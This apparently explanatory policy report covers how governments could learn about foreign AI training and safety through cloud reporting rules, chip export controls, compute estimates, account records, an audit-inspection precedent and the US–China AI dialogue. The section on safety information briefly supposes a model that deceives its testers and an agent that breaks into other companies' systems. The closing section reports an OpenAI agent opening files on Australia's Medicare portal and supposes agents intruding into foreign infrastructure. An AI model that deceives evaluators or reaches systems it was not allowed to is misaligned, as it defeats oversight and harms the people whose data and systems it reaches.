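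## Estimating foreign training runs from chips, clouds and account records

A developer that tells regulators nothing still buys chips, rents cloud servers and uses electricity, and some of its suppliers are in countries whose governments can question them. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to seek information about foreign customers' AI training from cloud companies.

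### Two American reporting proposals

The Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed that American cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers and of anyone who owned at least 25 percent of a customer. The companies would also have to report any deal that could let a foreign customer train a large model with abilities useful for cyberattacks.

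They would have had 15 days to report after the deal or after learning what it was for. A company could not have escaped by looking away, because the proposal counted wilful avoidance of the facts as knowledge. Each report would have covered:

- the customer's name, address, owners, means of payment and internet addresses;
- the estimated number of operations in the training run;
- its expected start and end dates;
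- the main type of chip;
- how the trained weights were protected, and any unauthorised access to weights or source code in the past four years.

A cloud company could fill in most of this from its own records. It would probably have had to ask the customer for the last item, and it had no obvious way to check the answer.

The cloud company, which American officials could easily reach, would have faced penalties of up to $250,000 or twice the value of the deal, whichever was higher.

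The second proposal, published in the Federal Register (2024) that September, covered developers in the United States. The Commerce Department had already required some of them to answer a survey in January 2024, and now wanted answers every quarter.

| | Cloud proposal, January 2024 | Developer proposal, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who would report | American cloud companies, also on behalf of foreign resellers | American citizens, residents and companies, and individuals in the United States |
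| Whose training | Foreign customers' | Their own |
| Threshold | Left to later rules | A run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or a cluster capable of more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second |
| Timing | Within 15 days | Every quarter, including plans for the next six months |
| Results of dangerous-capability tests | Not required | Required |
| Companies affected | 25 to 1,837 | 0 to 15 |

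An Nvidia H100, or the H800 version that DeepSeek used, can perform roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second in a number format common in AI training, so the cluster threshold was equivalent to about 100,000 such chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of them, about a fiftieth as many.

#### What a Chinese developer would have escaped

Neither proposal would have covered a Chinese company training on its own chips in China, because it used no American cloud provider and was not an American developer. An American subsidiary of that company that trained a model would have had to report its own runs, but not its parent's.

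Foreign developers might also have avoided the reporting requirement by renting chips outside the United States. The cloud proposal did not treat foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies as American providers, although a subsidiary that resold its parent's service could have had to report as a reseller. Some companies had earlier warned the Commerce Department that foreign customers might move to non-American clouds.

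A training run could also have been too small to report. The executive order provisionally set the threshold for cloud reports at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Unless the Commerce Department had chosen a lower one, even a Chinese developer that rented all its chips in Virginia would probably have stayed below it.

### What replaced them

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had called for both reporting duties, on 20 January 2025. Neither proposal appears to have become a final rule. FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) lists no final version of the cloud proposal, but the tracker is an automated index and may have missed one.

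The part about identifying customers is more likely to be revived, because it also rests on an order from January 2021, at the end of Trump's first term. That order relies on a national emergency over cyberattacks, which the president extended in March 2026 (Federal Register, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, 2026).

A week before it left office, the Biden administration issued its AI Diffusion Framework, which restricted exports of advanced chips worldwide. The framework also required data centre operators to track and regularly report where they deployed the chips, according to *Silent Saboteurs* (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025). The Trump administration abandoned the framework that spring and drafted a replacement with licensing tiers based on planned computing capacity (Tom's Hardware, *US govt revokes controversial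 AI hardware export rule*).

The Commerce Department withdrew that draft in March 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits*, 2026). A former official told Reuters that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration (Freifeld, 2026).

#### The chip export rule of January 2026

A narrower successor rule (Federal Register, 2026) has been in force since 15 January 2026. It allows the Commerce Department to consider exports to China of Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips case by case, whereas the department previously refused almost all of them. In return, the exporter must supply information about the Chinese buyer and the buyer's customers.

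The exporter must list remote users of the chips who are in China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran, or whose parent companies are based there. It must also describe how the buyer will check its customers and limit their use of the chips, including for training models. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment.

If Alibaba applied through Nvidia for H200 chips, American officials could learn which start-ups planned to rent them. Unlike under the cloud proposal, they would not receive the number of operations in each training run, and they would depend on what Alibaba told Nvidia.

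The rule also helps outsiders estimate how many chips China can import legally. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. An analyst who knows how many H200s Nvidia sells in the United States can calculate the maximum, though this would not include smuggled chips or chips made in China.

American export law clearly covers shipping a chip abroad, but it is less clear whether it covers renting out the same chip over the internet. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, is meant to give the Commerce Department power over remote access too. The bill's main purpose is to control access, but if it became law, the department could also make licences conditional on reports about training.

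### An estimate for Qwen3-Max

Without reports from suppliers, outsiders usually estimate training compute from a model's size and the amount of its training text. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, estimates that training Alibaba's Qwen3-Max took 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the most for any Chinese model in 2025. The model has 1 trillion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

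Luong gives no range, but under the basic formula (six operations per active parameter per token), the estimate of 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> implies that Qwen3-Max uses about 69 billion of its parameters for each token. Outsiders cannot check this because Alibaba did not publish the model's weights. They can see what share of their parameters other Chinese models use, and the table applies those shares to Qwen3-Max.

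| Assumption about Qwen3-Max | Active parameters | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Same share as Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 (3.2%) | 32 billion | 0.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Same share as MiniMax's models (4.3%) | 43 billion | 0.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Share implied by Luong's figure (6.9%) | 69 billion | 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Same share as an earlier Qwen3 flagship (9.4%) | 94 billion | 2.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
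| All parameters active | 1 trillion | 21.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

The estimates in the first four rows are all plausible, and the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> is in the middle of them. An outside estimate is therefore a good reason for the European Commission to ask Alibaba about the model, but weak evidence that it is above the threshold. An analyst who mistakes total parameters for active ones would get the estimate in the last row, which is about 14 times Luong's figure and would put Qwen3-Max over California's threshold as well.

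The same uncertainty matters much less for comparing countries. Luong estimates that xAI's Grok 4, the largest American run of 2025, used 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, 25 times the highest plausible figure for Qwen3-Max.

### Chips, factories and electricity

If a developer publishes how long its chips ran, outsiders can estimate training compute in a second way:

training compute = number of chips × seconds × top speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved

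DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million chip-hours for V3, or 10<sup>10</sup> chip-seconds. Chips in large training runs often achieve 30 to 40 percent of their top speed, which would put V3's training at 3 to 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The estimate from V3's parameters and tokens, 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, is within that range. The agreement makes DeepSeek's account more believable but doesn't independently confirm it, because DeepSeek supplied both the chip-hours and the token count.

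#### Satellite images and power data

Satellite images can show a data centre's buildings, cooling equipment and electrical substations. Analysts use these, along with any planning records and power contracts they can find, to estimate how much electricity the site can use and how many chips that would support.

By the equation above, Alibaba would have needed about 5,500 H800 chips for 90 days to train Qwen3-Max, if the chips achieved 35 percent of their top speed. At roughly 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, the chips would use about 8 megawatts. A large data centre uses many times that, so an analyst looking at a satellite image could not tell the training run from ordinary cloud business in the same building.

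A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would need about 37,000 such chips and 55 megawatts for the same 90 days. That would be easier to notice, and less efficient Chinese chips would need even more power. But a photograph of the site would not show who is renting the chips, or whether the chips are training a new model or serving users of an existing one.

Subsidies give some clues about where to look. Luong reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud companies' electricity bills by up to half, often for data centres that use Chinese chips.

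#### National totals

Import and production figures can put an upper limit on estimates of the computing power all Chinese developers have together. Imports are easier to count if the seller is a listed company such as Nvidia, which reports its sales. Estimates of Chinese production depend partly on the yield, the share of each silicon wafer's chips that work.

Goujon and colleagues cite a Financial Times report that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, had raised the yield for Huawei's Ascend AI chips from 20 to 40 percent in about a year. An analyst who knew exactly how many wafers SMIC processed but used the old yield would have missed half the working chips.

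Foreign suppliers may know more about Chinese production than they publish. In early 2025, engineers from Dutch and Japanese companies could still service their machines in Chinese chip factories. The companies argued that if they left, they would no longer see how the factories use the machines or how China's production is progressing, according to Goujon and colleagues. The companies also wanted to keep the business, but their argument is reasonable, because a government that forbids a supplier to deal with China also loses what the supplier could have told it.

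Spending figures are less reliable. Luong cites an estimate that China's main cloud companies would invest less than $40 billion in 2025 and another that put investment in China at $98 billion. The estimates probably cover different sets of companies, but a regulator who used one without checking which companies it covers could be off by more than a factor of two.

### The dispute over DeepSeek's training cost

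DeepSeek multiplied chip-hours by an assumed rental price to estimate that training V3 cost $5.6 million. By the same method, turning V3 into R1 cost only about $294,000. After R1's release in January 2025, many commentators treated the $5.6 million as the cost of building a model that could compete with OpenAI's.

SemiAnalysis disputed this reading at the end of that month. It estimated that DeepSeek and its sister company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had access to around 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the family that includes the H100 and H800, and that the servers had cost about $1.6 billion. DeepSeek has not confirmed those figures. A month later, Goujon and colleagues noted that estimates of its chip numbers varied widely.

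Both figures could be right, because DeepSeek's is the rental value of one successful run and SemiAnalysis's is the purchase price of equipment the companies could use for years. If the companies did have 50,000 chips, all of them running together could have supplied V3's chip-hours in just over two days. The rest of the time was available for failed experiments, other models, customers and High-Flyer's own business.

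To judge whether a company could train a much larger model next year, a regulator needs to know how many chips the company has, and DeepSeek did not have to publish that number.

Prices also provide a partial check on DeepSeek's claim that its models are cheap to run. Goujon and colleagues found that Nebius, a cloud company outside China, charged $2.40 per million output tokens for R1, compared with $2.19 from DeepSeek and $60 from OpenAI for o1. Nebius had no reason to subsidise a Chinese competitor's model, so R1's low price probably reflected an efficient design. The prices support DeepSeek's claim about running costs, but they don't show what it spent on training.

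### Account records at Anthropic

American developers can see who uses their models, which chip counts don't show. A company that wants to distil a hosted model (train its own model on the answers) has to send requests to the developer's servers, which usually record them.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting answers from its Claude models on a large scale. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed them as follows:

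| Company | Exchanges | Main abilities sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Programming and use of software tools |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Programming, use of tools and control of a computer |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning and grading of answers |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for less than 1 percent of the total. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens, DeepSeek would have collected about 300 million, compared with the 14.8 trillion it used to train V3. Those tokens could still matter, because developers use far less data in later training than in pre-training, and good examples of reasoning are especially valuable at that stage.

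Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, data attached to the requests and the infrastructure behind the accounts. In some cases, other companies had seen the same activity on their own services. Anthropic linked some accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot AI staff. It reported that when it released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

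Account records are more specific evidence of copying than a model's test scores or writing style. However, Anthropic published its conclusions without the records, so outsiders cannot check whether it attributed the accounts correctly. The records also show only that someone collected the answers, not how much the answers improved a later model.

Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome. It competes with all three companies, does not offer Claude in China, and used the same announcement to argue for export controls on chips. It said that distillation on this scale also requires advanced chips, and that people unaware of the distillation might take rapid Chinese progress as proof that the controls had failed.

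Several Chinese companies have denied relying on such copying, but it is unclear whether any of the three has answered Anthropic's evidence in detail. A company could reply that other people used the accounts, that its staff were only comparing Claude with its own models, or that it never trained on Claude's answers. Comparison alone would hardly explain 13 million exchanges, but it might explain a much smaller number.

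A regulator could check such replies by demanding the records from Anthropic, which is under the jurisdiction of American courts. The 2024 cloud proposal would not have given regulators these records, because it covered services on which customers can run their own software, and customers who send questions to Claude are not running their own software.

### Safety information that suppliers do not have

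Compute estimates are also a poor guide to sudden changes in what a model can do. The fine-tuning that made GLM-5.3 much better at hacking than GLM-5.2 probably took far less computing power than pre-training, so someone watching Z.ai's electricity use could easily have missed it.

A supplier also cannot tell whether a developer uses its chips responsibly. If two companies rented the same number of chips for the same three months, their bills would look the same even if only one of them tested whether its model would help with biological weapons.

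The cloud proposal came closest to covering incidents, because its report would have included unauthorised access to a model's weights. It would not have required cloud companies to report a model that deceived its testers or an agent that broke into another company's systems, and they might not have known about either.

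## How American inspectors gained access to Chinese audit papers

Developers' files contain the safety information that suppliers lack. In finance, China has opened similar files to a foreign regulator. In 2022, after more than a decade of refusals, it let American inspectors read the working papers of accounting firms that audit Chinese companies listed in the United States. About 200 of those companies faced losing their American listings if China refused again.

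### Two sets of rules that an auditor could not both obey

A company whose shares trade on an American exchange must hire an auditor registered with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. PCAOB inspectors judge whether the audit met American standards by reading the auditor's working papers, which record what the auditor checked and what it found, rather than by auditing the company again.

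The requirement applies wherever the auditor is based. More than 50 jurisdictions complied with it and only mainland China and Hong Kong did not, according to *Statement by Chair Gensler on Agreement Governing Inspections and Investigations* (Gensler, 2022). Gary Gensler was then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets.

Lee (2022) explains in *Updates on Audit Oversight Cooperation Between U.S. PCAOB and Chinese Authorities* that Chinese law made compliance nearly impossible. Under rules from 2009, a foreign regulator needed approval to inspect an auditor in mainland China. Even then, Chinese officials had to lead the inspection, or the foreign regulator had to rely on their results. A 2019 amendment to the Securities Law barred foreign regulators from collecting evidence in China on their own. It also barred anyone in China from sending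 securities business documents abroad without official consent. The Data Security Law added another approval requirement in 2021.

An auditor in Shanghai therefore risked punishment at home if it gave its papers to the PCAOB, but it broke American rules if it refused. For years refusing was safer, because Chinese companies could keep their American listings anyway.

Two attempts at cooperation failed to solve the problem. A 2013 memorandum covered exchanges of information for enforcement cases but not regular inspections. In 2016 the two sides tried a pilot inspection of one Chinese firm, but the PCAOB could not finish it because the Chinese authorities withheld some papers and blacked out parts of others. The authorities said the papers might contain sensitive information or state secrets.

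### A deadline for every company at once

The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act became law on 18 December 2020, eight months after Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, admitted that employees had fabricated sales. Under the Act, the PCAOB decides each year whether a foreign government is preventing complete inspections. If so, the SEC draws up a list of the companies that use auditors in that jurisdiction. As first passed, the Act required the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares after three consecutive years on the list. The count began with 2021, so the first bans could have come in 2024.

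Miller Canfield's *U.S. and China Sign Statement of Protocol on China-Based Audit Firms Inspection* (2022) points out that the PCAOB's decision covers a whole jurisdiction, not individual audit firms. This was probably the Act's most important feature. Chinese law prevented any auditor from fixing the problem alone, so punishing auditors one by one would have achieved little. Under the Act, if Chinese officials withheld the papers of a single oil company, they endangered the listings of every Chinese company with a local auditor. By contrast, the EU's power to restrict AI models applies to one provider at a time.

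In December 2021 the PCAOB (2021) formally found that it could not completely inspect audit firms in mainland China or Hong Kong. Fifteen firms there had signed audit reports for 191 public companies worth a combined $1.9 trillion or so. The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), the PCAOB's main counterpart, objected in a statement published by China's State Council that the PCAOB's report did not describe China's efforts objectively.

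Four months later the CSRC was helping the PCAOB obtain documents for three investigations. In April 2022 the CSRC published draft secrecy rules that no longer required Chinese officials to do most of the inspection work, according to Davis Polk's *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight* (2022). The final rules took effect in March 2023.

The PCAOB, the CSRC and China's finance ministry signed a protocol on 26 August 2022. Two weeks earlier, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, had announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Lee reads this as a likely signal that Beijing would put national security ahead of the benefits of an American listing. China may have found it easier to open the remaining files once some of its most sensitive companies were leaving the exchange.

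### The terms of the protocol

Neither side has published the agreement, so the table compares American summaries, mainly as Miller Canfield reports them, with the CSRC's account in Mondo Visione's *China Securities Regulatory Commission Officials Answered Reporter Question* (2022).

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the audits | The PCAOB chose alone | Both sides planned the inspections together |
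| Obtaining the papers | Inspectors saw complete papers with nothing blacked out | The papers reached the inspectors through the CSRC |
| Sensitive data | Inspectors could only view certain data, such as personal details | The Chinese side treated such data separately, as the agreement allowed |
| Keeping copies | The PCAOB could keep whatever it needed to support its findings and pass it to the SEC | Not mentioned |
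| Interviews | Investigators questioned witnesses directly and made their own transcripts | Chinese officials took part and assisted |

These accounts are mostly consistent. The PCAOB could choose an audit without Chinese approval and then ask the CSRC to deliver the papers. This allowed Chinese officials to maintain that no foreign regulator was collecting evidence in China on its own. It may also have let them see the papers first, although the PCAOB reported that they removed nothing.

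The rule on sensitive data let inspectors read restricted data without routinely taking copies, but they could keep a restricted page if they needed it as evidence. China could therefore limit how much data left the country without restricting what inspectors could read. The PCAOB had already used view-only procedures in some other jurisdictions.

Working in Hong Kong, which is part of China but has its own legal system, also helped the inspectors. They received papers from the mainland firm there.

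### Eight audits in nine weeks

The PCAOB treated the first inspections as a test of the agreement. According to its *FACT SHEET* (2022) of 15 December, it sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks between September and November. The staff inspected two firms, KPMG Huazhen in mainland China and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in Hong Kong.

The staff deliberately chose the kinds of audit that China had previously refused to open, including those of large state-owned companies and companies in sensitive industries. They began with five audits and later added three, one because of something a firm disclosed on the first day. Being able to add audits mattered because a regulator that must name every file in advance gives the other side time to prepare. The staff also asked for documents in two batches, one halfway through and one at the end, to see whether the Chinese authorities would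 keep to the schedule. Both batches arrived on time.

On 15 December 2022, less than four months after signing the protocol, the PCAOB withdrew its finding of obstruction, and the threatened trading bans never took effect.

The PCAOB published its inspection reports in May 2023. It found serious deficiencies in all four KPMG Huazhen audits it had examined and in three of the four PwC audits. In these cases the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, but the company's accounts were not necessarily false. The PCAOB had said in December 2022 that the early findings resembled those from first inspections in other countries. In November 2023 it fined PwC's mainland and Hong Kong firms a total of $7 million because staff had shared answers to internal training tests.

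Eight audits are a small sample compared with the 191 companies counted in 2021. But because the cases chosen were difficult, the result is more convincing than one from a random sample of the same size.

#### Whether the access still holds

Access seems to have continued, although there is little public evidence for 2026. The PCAOB can declare an obstruction at any time, and there appears to be no record that it has done so again for China. In July 2025, on Erica Williams's last day as chair, the PCAOB permanently barred a Hong Kong audit firm over its work for Luckin Coffee and two other companies. Williams attributed the case to the PCAOB's "unique access", according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day*. The case shows that the PCAOB could still use evidence it had obtained, but it may have collected that evidence much earlier.

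The threat behind the agreement has become stronger. In December 2022 Congress shortened the period before a trading ban from three years to two.

### Whether the same approach could open AI developers' files

Illinois has already applied the idea of independent audits to AI, but no AI policy writer appears to have examined in detail what the dispute over Chinese auditors implies for AI disclosure. The comparison here is therefore an inference from the two cases and has not been tried in practice.

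#### Less to lose abroad

The threat of delisting worked because Chinese companies wanted American investors' money. Alibaba and Baidu, which both develop AI models, were among the 173 companies on the SEC's list in December 2022, according to China Briefing's *US Securities Body Gains Full Access to Audit Records*. The SEC might be able to put similar pressure on these two companies over AI. It could not pressure DeepSeek this way, because it is privately held, or MiniMax and Z.ai's parent company, because they listed in Hong Kong. Alibaba is less exposed than it was, because its shares also trade in Hong Kong. A developer that only gives its weights away may have no licence or foreign income to lose.

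The nearest equivalent to delisting would be a law that stopped American companies from using or hosting new models from any country that blocked inspections. Like the audit law, it would penalize a whole industry for one refusal. It would also hurt American users such as Airbnb, as delisting would have hurt American shareholders. The threat would be stronger if Chinese developers came to depend on selling access to hosted models, as Alibaba may now that it has withheld the weights of its latest flagship model.

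#### No auditor and no agreed standard

The PCAOB inspected accounting firms that had registered with it voluntarily and already kept papers for every audit, so it never had to search Alibaba's offices. Most Chinese AI developers are not known to have an independent evaluator with comparable files. Foreign inspectors would therefore have to ask for the developers' own records, which Beijing would probably find much harder to accept.

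The inspectors also applied written auditing standards that firms in more than 50 other jurisdictions already followed. These standards made it possible to define complete access, and China could agree to it without accepting a rule invented for Chinese companies. AI testing has no such standard. CAISI and Epoch AI disagreed on how far GLM-5.3 was behind American models in cyber skills. An inspector who read all of Z.ai's test records would still have no accepted basis for deciding whether the company had tested enough.

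However, some useful checks do not depend on a standard. An inspector could find out whether a company had run the tests it claimed, whether the published scores matched its records, and whether it had left out worse results. An agreement limited to these checks would be narrower than the one on auditing, but it would cover much of what outside testing cannot reveal.

Inspecting AI models would also be difficult because they change quickly. An audit covers a financial year that has already ended, so little is lost if an inspection takes nine weeks. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 less than nine weeks after it released GLM-5.2, and the newer model was far better at hacking. Inspectors who started a nine-week inspection on the day GLM-5.2 came out would have reported on an outdated model.

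#### Records that are more sensitive than accounts

The CSRC could make its concession partly because it had argued that audit papers generally do not contain state secrets or large amounts of user data. Lee quotes the CSRC as saying that the papers mainly show whether an auditor checked the accounts properly. He doubts that the argument holds for large state companies in strategic industries, whose papers might indirectly reveal national plans.

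The same argument would be much harder to make for AI. Records of cyber tests can contain working attacks on software that has not been fixed yet, and security records describe how a company protects its unreleased weights. China's proposed export list would also restrict the export of training methods for its most capable models. View-only access would stop an inspector from taking the file home, but a specialist could remember a training method after reading about it once. The two governments could exclude training methods and limit the inspection to test results, but inspectors would then learn less about how the model came to behave as it does.

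China might also demand to inspect American developers in return. This was hardly an issue with audits, because American companies do not depend on Chinese stock exchanges. Chinese officials have an obvious interest in how Anthropic tests its models, but they could not threaten to shut the company out of the Chinese market, because it does not offer Claude there.

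## International reporting schemes and the US–China dialogue on AI

No international scheme requires an AI developer to show a foreign government its test results. Some schemes publish information that companies volunteer, while others bring officials or scientists together to compare methods and evidence. Few Chinese developers take part. In September 2026, the United States and China separately agreed to tell each other about AI incidents.

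### Four voluntary schemes

| Scheme | Who reports what | Who receives it | Who checks it | Chinese participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul, 2024) | Companies publish a safety framework and explain how they apply it | The public, with more detail for home governments | Nobody | Zhipu signed |
| OECD reporting framework (2025) | Companies answer a questionnaire on how they manage risks | The OECD, which publishes the answers | Nobody | No company in the first round |
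| International network of AI safety institutes (2024) | Government institutes share test methods and results | Each other | The institutes compare their results | China is not a member |
| UN scientific panel and dialogue (2025) | Experts summarise existing research | UN member states | The panel's own experts | Chinese scientists sit on the panel |

Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and a few others joined later. They promised to set thresholds for severe risks and to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

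A signatory may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive information, but it should still share them with "trusted actors", including its home government. For Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, that is the Chinese government. Even if Zhipu kept every commitment, a regulator in Brussels might see only the public version. No organisation supervises the commitments, so Zhipu faced no formal consequence when the deadline passed and it had shown no evidence of carrying them out.

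The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, runs a reporting framework for the code of conduct that the G7 agreed in its Hiroshima process in 2023. Companies fill in a questionnaire on how they identify risks, protect their model weights and respond to incidents, among other things. Because they all answer the same questions, their answers are easier to compare than system cards. Twenty organisations took part in the first round in 2025. Participation is voluntary, and the OECD does not check the answers against internal records.

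The network of safety institutes began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In its first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers ran the same tests on an open-weight model from Meta to see why their results differed. Such exercises could help governments trust each other's tests of Chinese models. But the network has no power over developers, and its members see only what companies agree to show them.

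The UN panel has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity. No more than two may have the same nationality. They assess published research for an annual report, which governments discuss at a separate Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel cannot demand documents from DeepSeek or OpenAI. The United States voted against its appointment in February 2026. That September, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

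In October, about 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to oversee incident reports and standards for containing advanced AI, as 黃 (2026) reports in *400科學家促設國際機構監管AI*. They argued that developers should first keep frontier models isolated from outside networks, under independent supervision, and that voluntary commitments were not enough.

An international reporting body could only pass on what companies and governments told it, and most governments are told little. In November, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) used public information to assess 24 countries in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*. Fewer than 30 percent, or at most seven, had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

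### China's international bodies

In February 2025 China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which describes itself as the counterpart of foreign AI safety institutes. It is a network of existing Chinese institutions and includes prominent figures such as Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that CnAISDA's main job was to represent China in international discussions. As of June 2025, it did not appear to be set up to test models itself.

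CAISI could therefore discuss methods with CnAISDA but could not expect a test report from it. Other Chinese institutions, such as CAICT, do run tests, and CnAISDA might be able to arrange an exchange with them. Singer and colleagues think the claim by CnAISDA's leaders to have government support is credible but could not establish its exact relationship with the government, so it is unclear what CnAISDA could promise on Beijing's behalf.

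The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an organisation of states that was launched in Shanghai in July 2026. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) lists Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan, Russia, Senegal and South Africa among WAICO's 29 founding members. No major Western democracy joined. At the launch, President Xi Jinping promised to help developing countries build their AI skills and called for laws, technical monitoring and emergency response systems to make AI safer. China also plans to offer about 5,000 training places through regional forums.

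None of the commitments Chatham House describes would require a member state or developer to share test results or incident reports. That is a missed opportunity for countries such as South Africa, which has no domestic duty to report serious incidents caused by general-purpose AI. WAICO members could ask China to pass on what its developers report at home, but they may have joined for other reasons. Roytburg reports that Pakistan warned the UN Security Council against using safety measures to deny countries access to technology.

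The report by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh has more on disclosure. It comes from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference and calls for governments to coordinate model tests, verify companies' safety commitments and share incident reports. The contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent, MiniMax, the British Standards Institution and European researchers, but not DeepSeek, Moonshot AI or Z.ai. The report states that it represents no contributor's official position. It is therefore evidence that the ideas are acceptable to discuss in China, but much weaker evidence that any company would follow them.

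### The incident channel and the dialogue

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, but the meeting did not lead to regular talks. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*.

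This puts senior leaders who already meet often in charge of the dialogue. It also makes AI safety part of the same negotiations as tariffs and chips, where either side could withhold cooperation on it to gain something else. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi were due to discuss AI again, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, as Global Times reports in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

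#### Two versions of the September agreement

Bessent had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents related to national security. After Trump and Xi met in Washington on 24 September, each government published its own version of what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
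| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The White House claimed that both leaders had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text does not use it. The difference probably matters only if an official later argues that an "SI incident" must involve an exceptionally powerful system.

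More importantly, neither text defines an incident. Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the term covered a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. Bessent's proposal was limited to national security, but the published texts are not. Officials could read them broadly enough to include a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, or narrowly enough to include only crises.

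#### What November produced

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange would show each government how the other tests models, but not necessarily the results for any particular model.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

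No written statement from the talks includes this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance or what counts as a major military operation. An outsider could hardly check compliance by watching a weapon in use, because either a commander or a machine might have decided on the same strike.

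A separate session of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. There appears to be no public report that it took place. According to a South China Morning Post story summarised in Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, the status of both the dialogue and the incident mechanism was unclear in December, and Bessent and He did not seem to have held a follow-up meeting on AI during the Shenzhen summit. The only known result is therefore an oral understanding about military decisions, which gives neither government new information about commercial models.

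#### What the channel could carry

Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, describes a case where a direct line between the two governments would help. If an American company's AI agents broke into sensitive Chinese infrastructure, or the reverse, it is unclear how one government would convince the other that the break-in was not deliberate. A call within hours could prevent retaliation, even if it revealed little about the model.

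A government can only warn of an incident it knows about. OpenAI did not know for at least six weeks that its agent had opened files on Australia's Medicare portal. No general federal law requires an American developer to report such an event to the federal government. California can pass on its incident reports, but they might arrive too late to help or not cover such an event at all.

China's four-hour deadline for reporting serious network incidents would allow a much earlier warning. It would help most if the incident affected the Chinese company's own systems, and less if the company's AI agent had broken into a network abroad. If someone else were running a Chinese open-weight model, neither government would necessarily learn of an incident. An incident channel therefore needs domestic reporting duties, which neither government's September text mentions.

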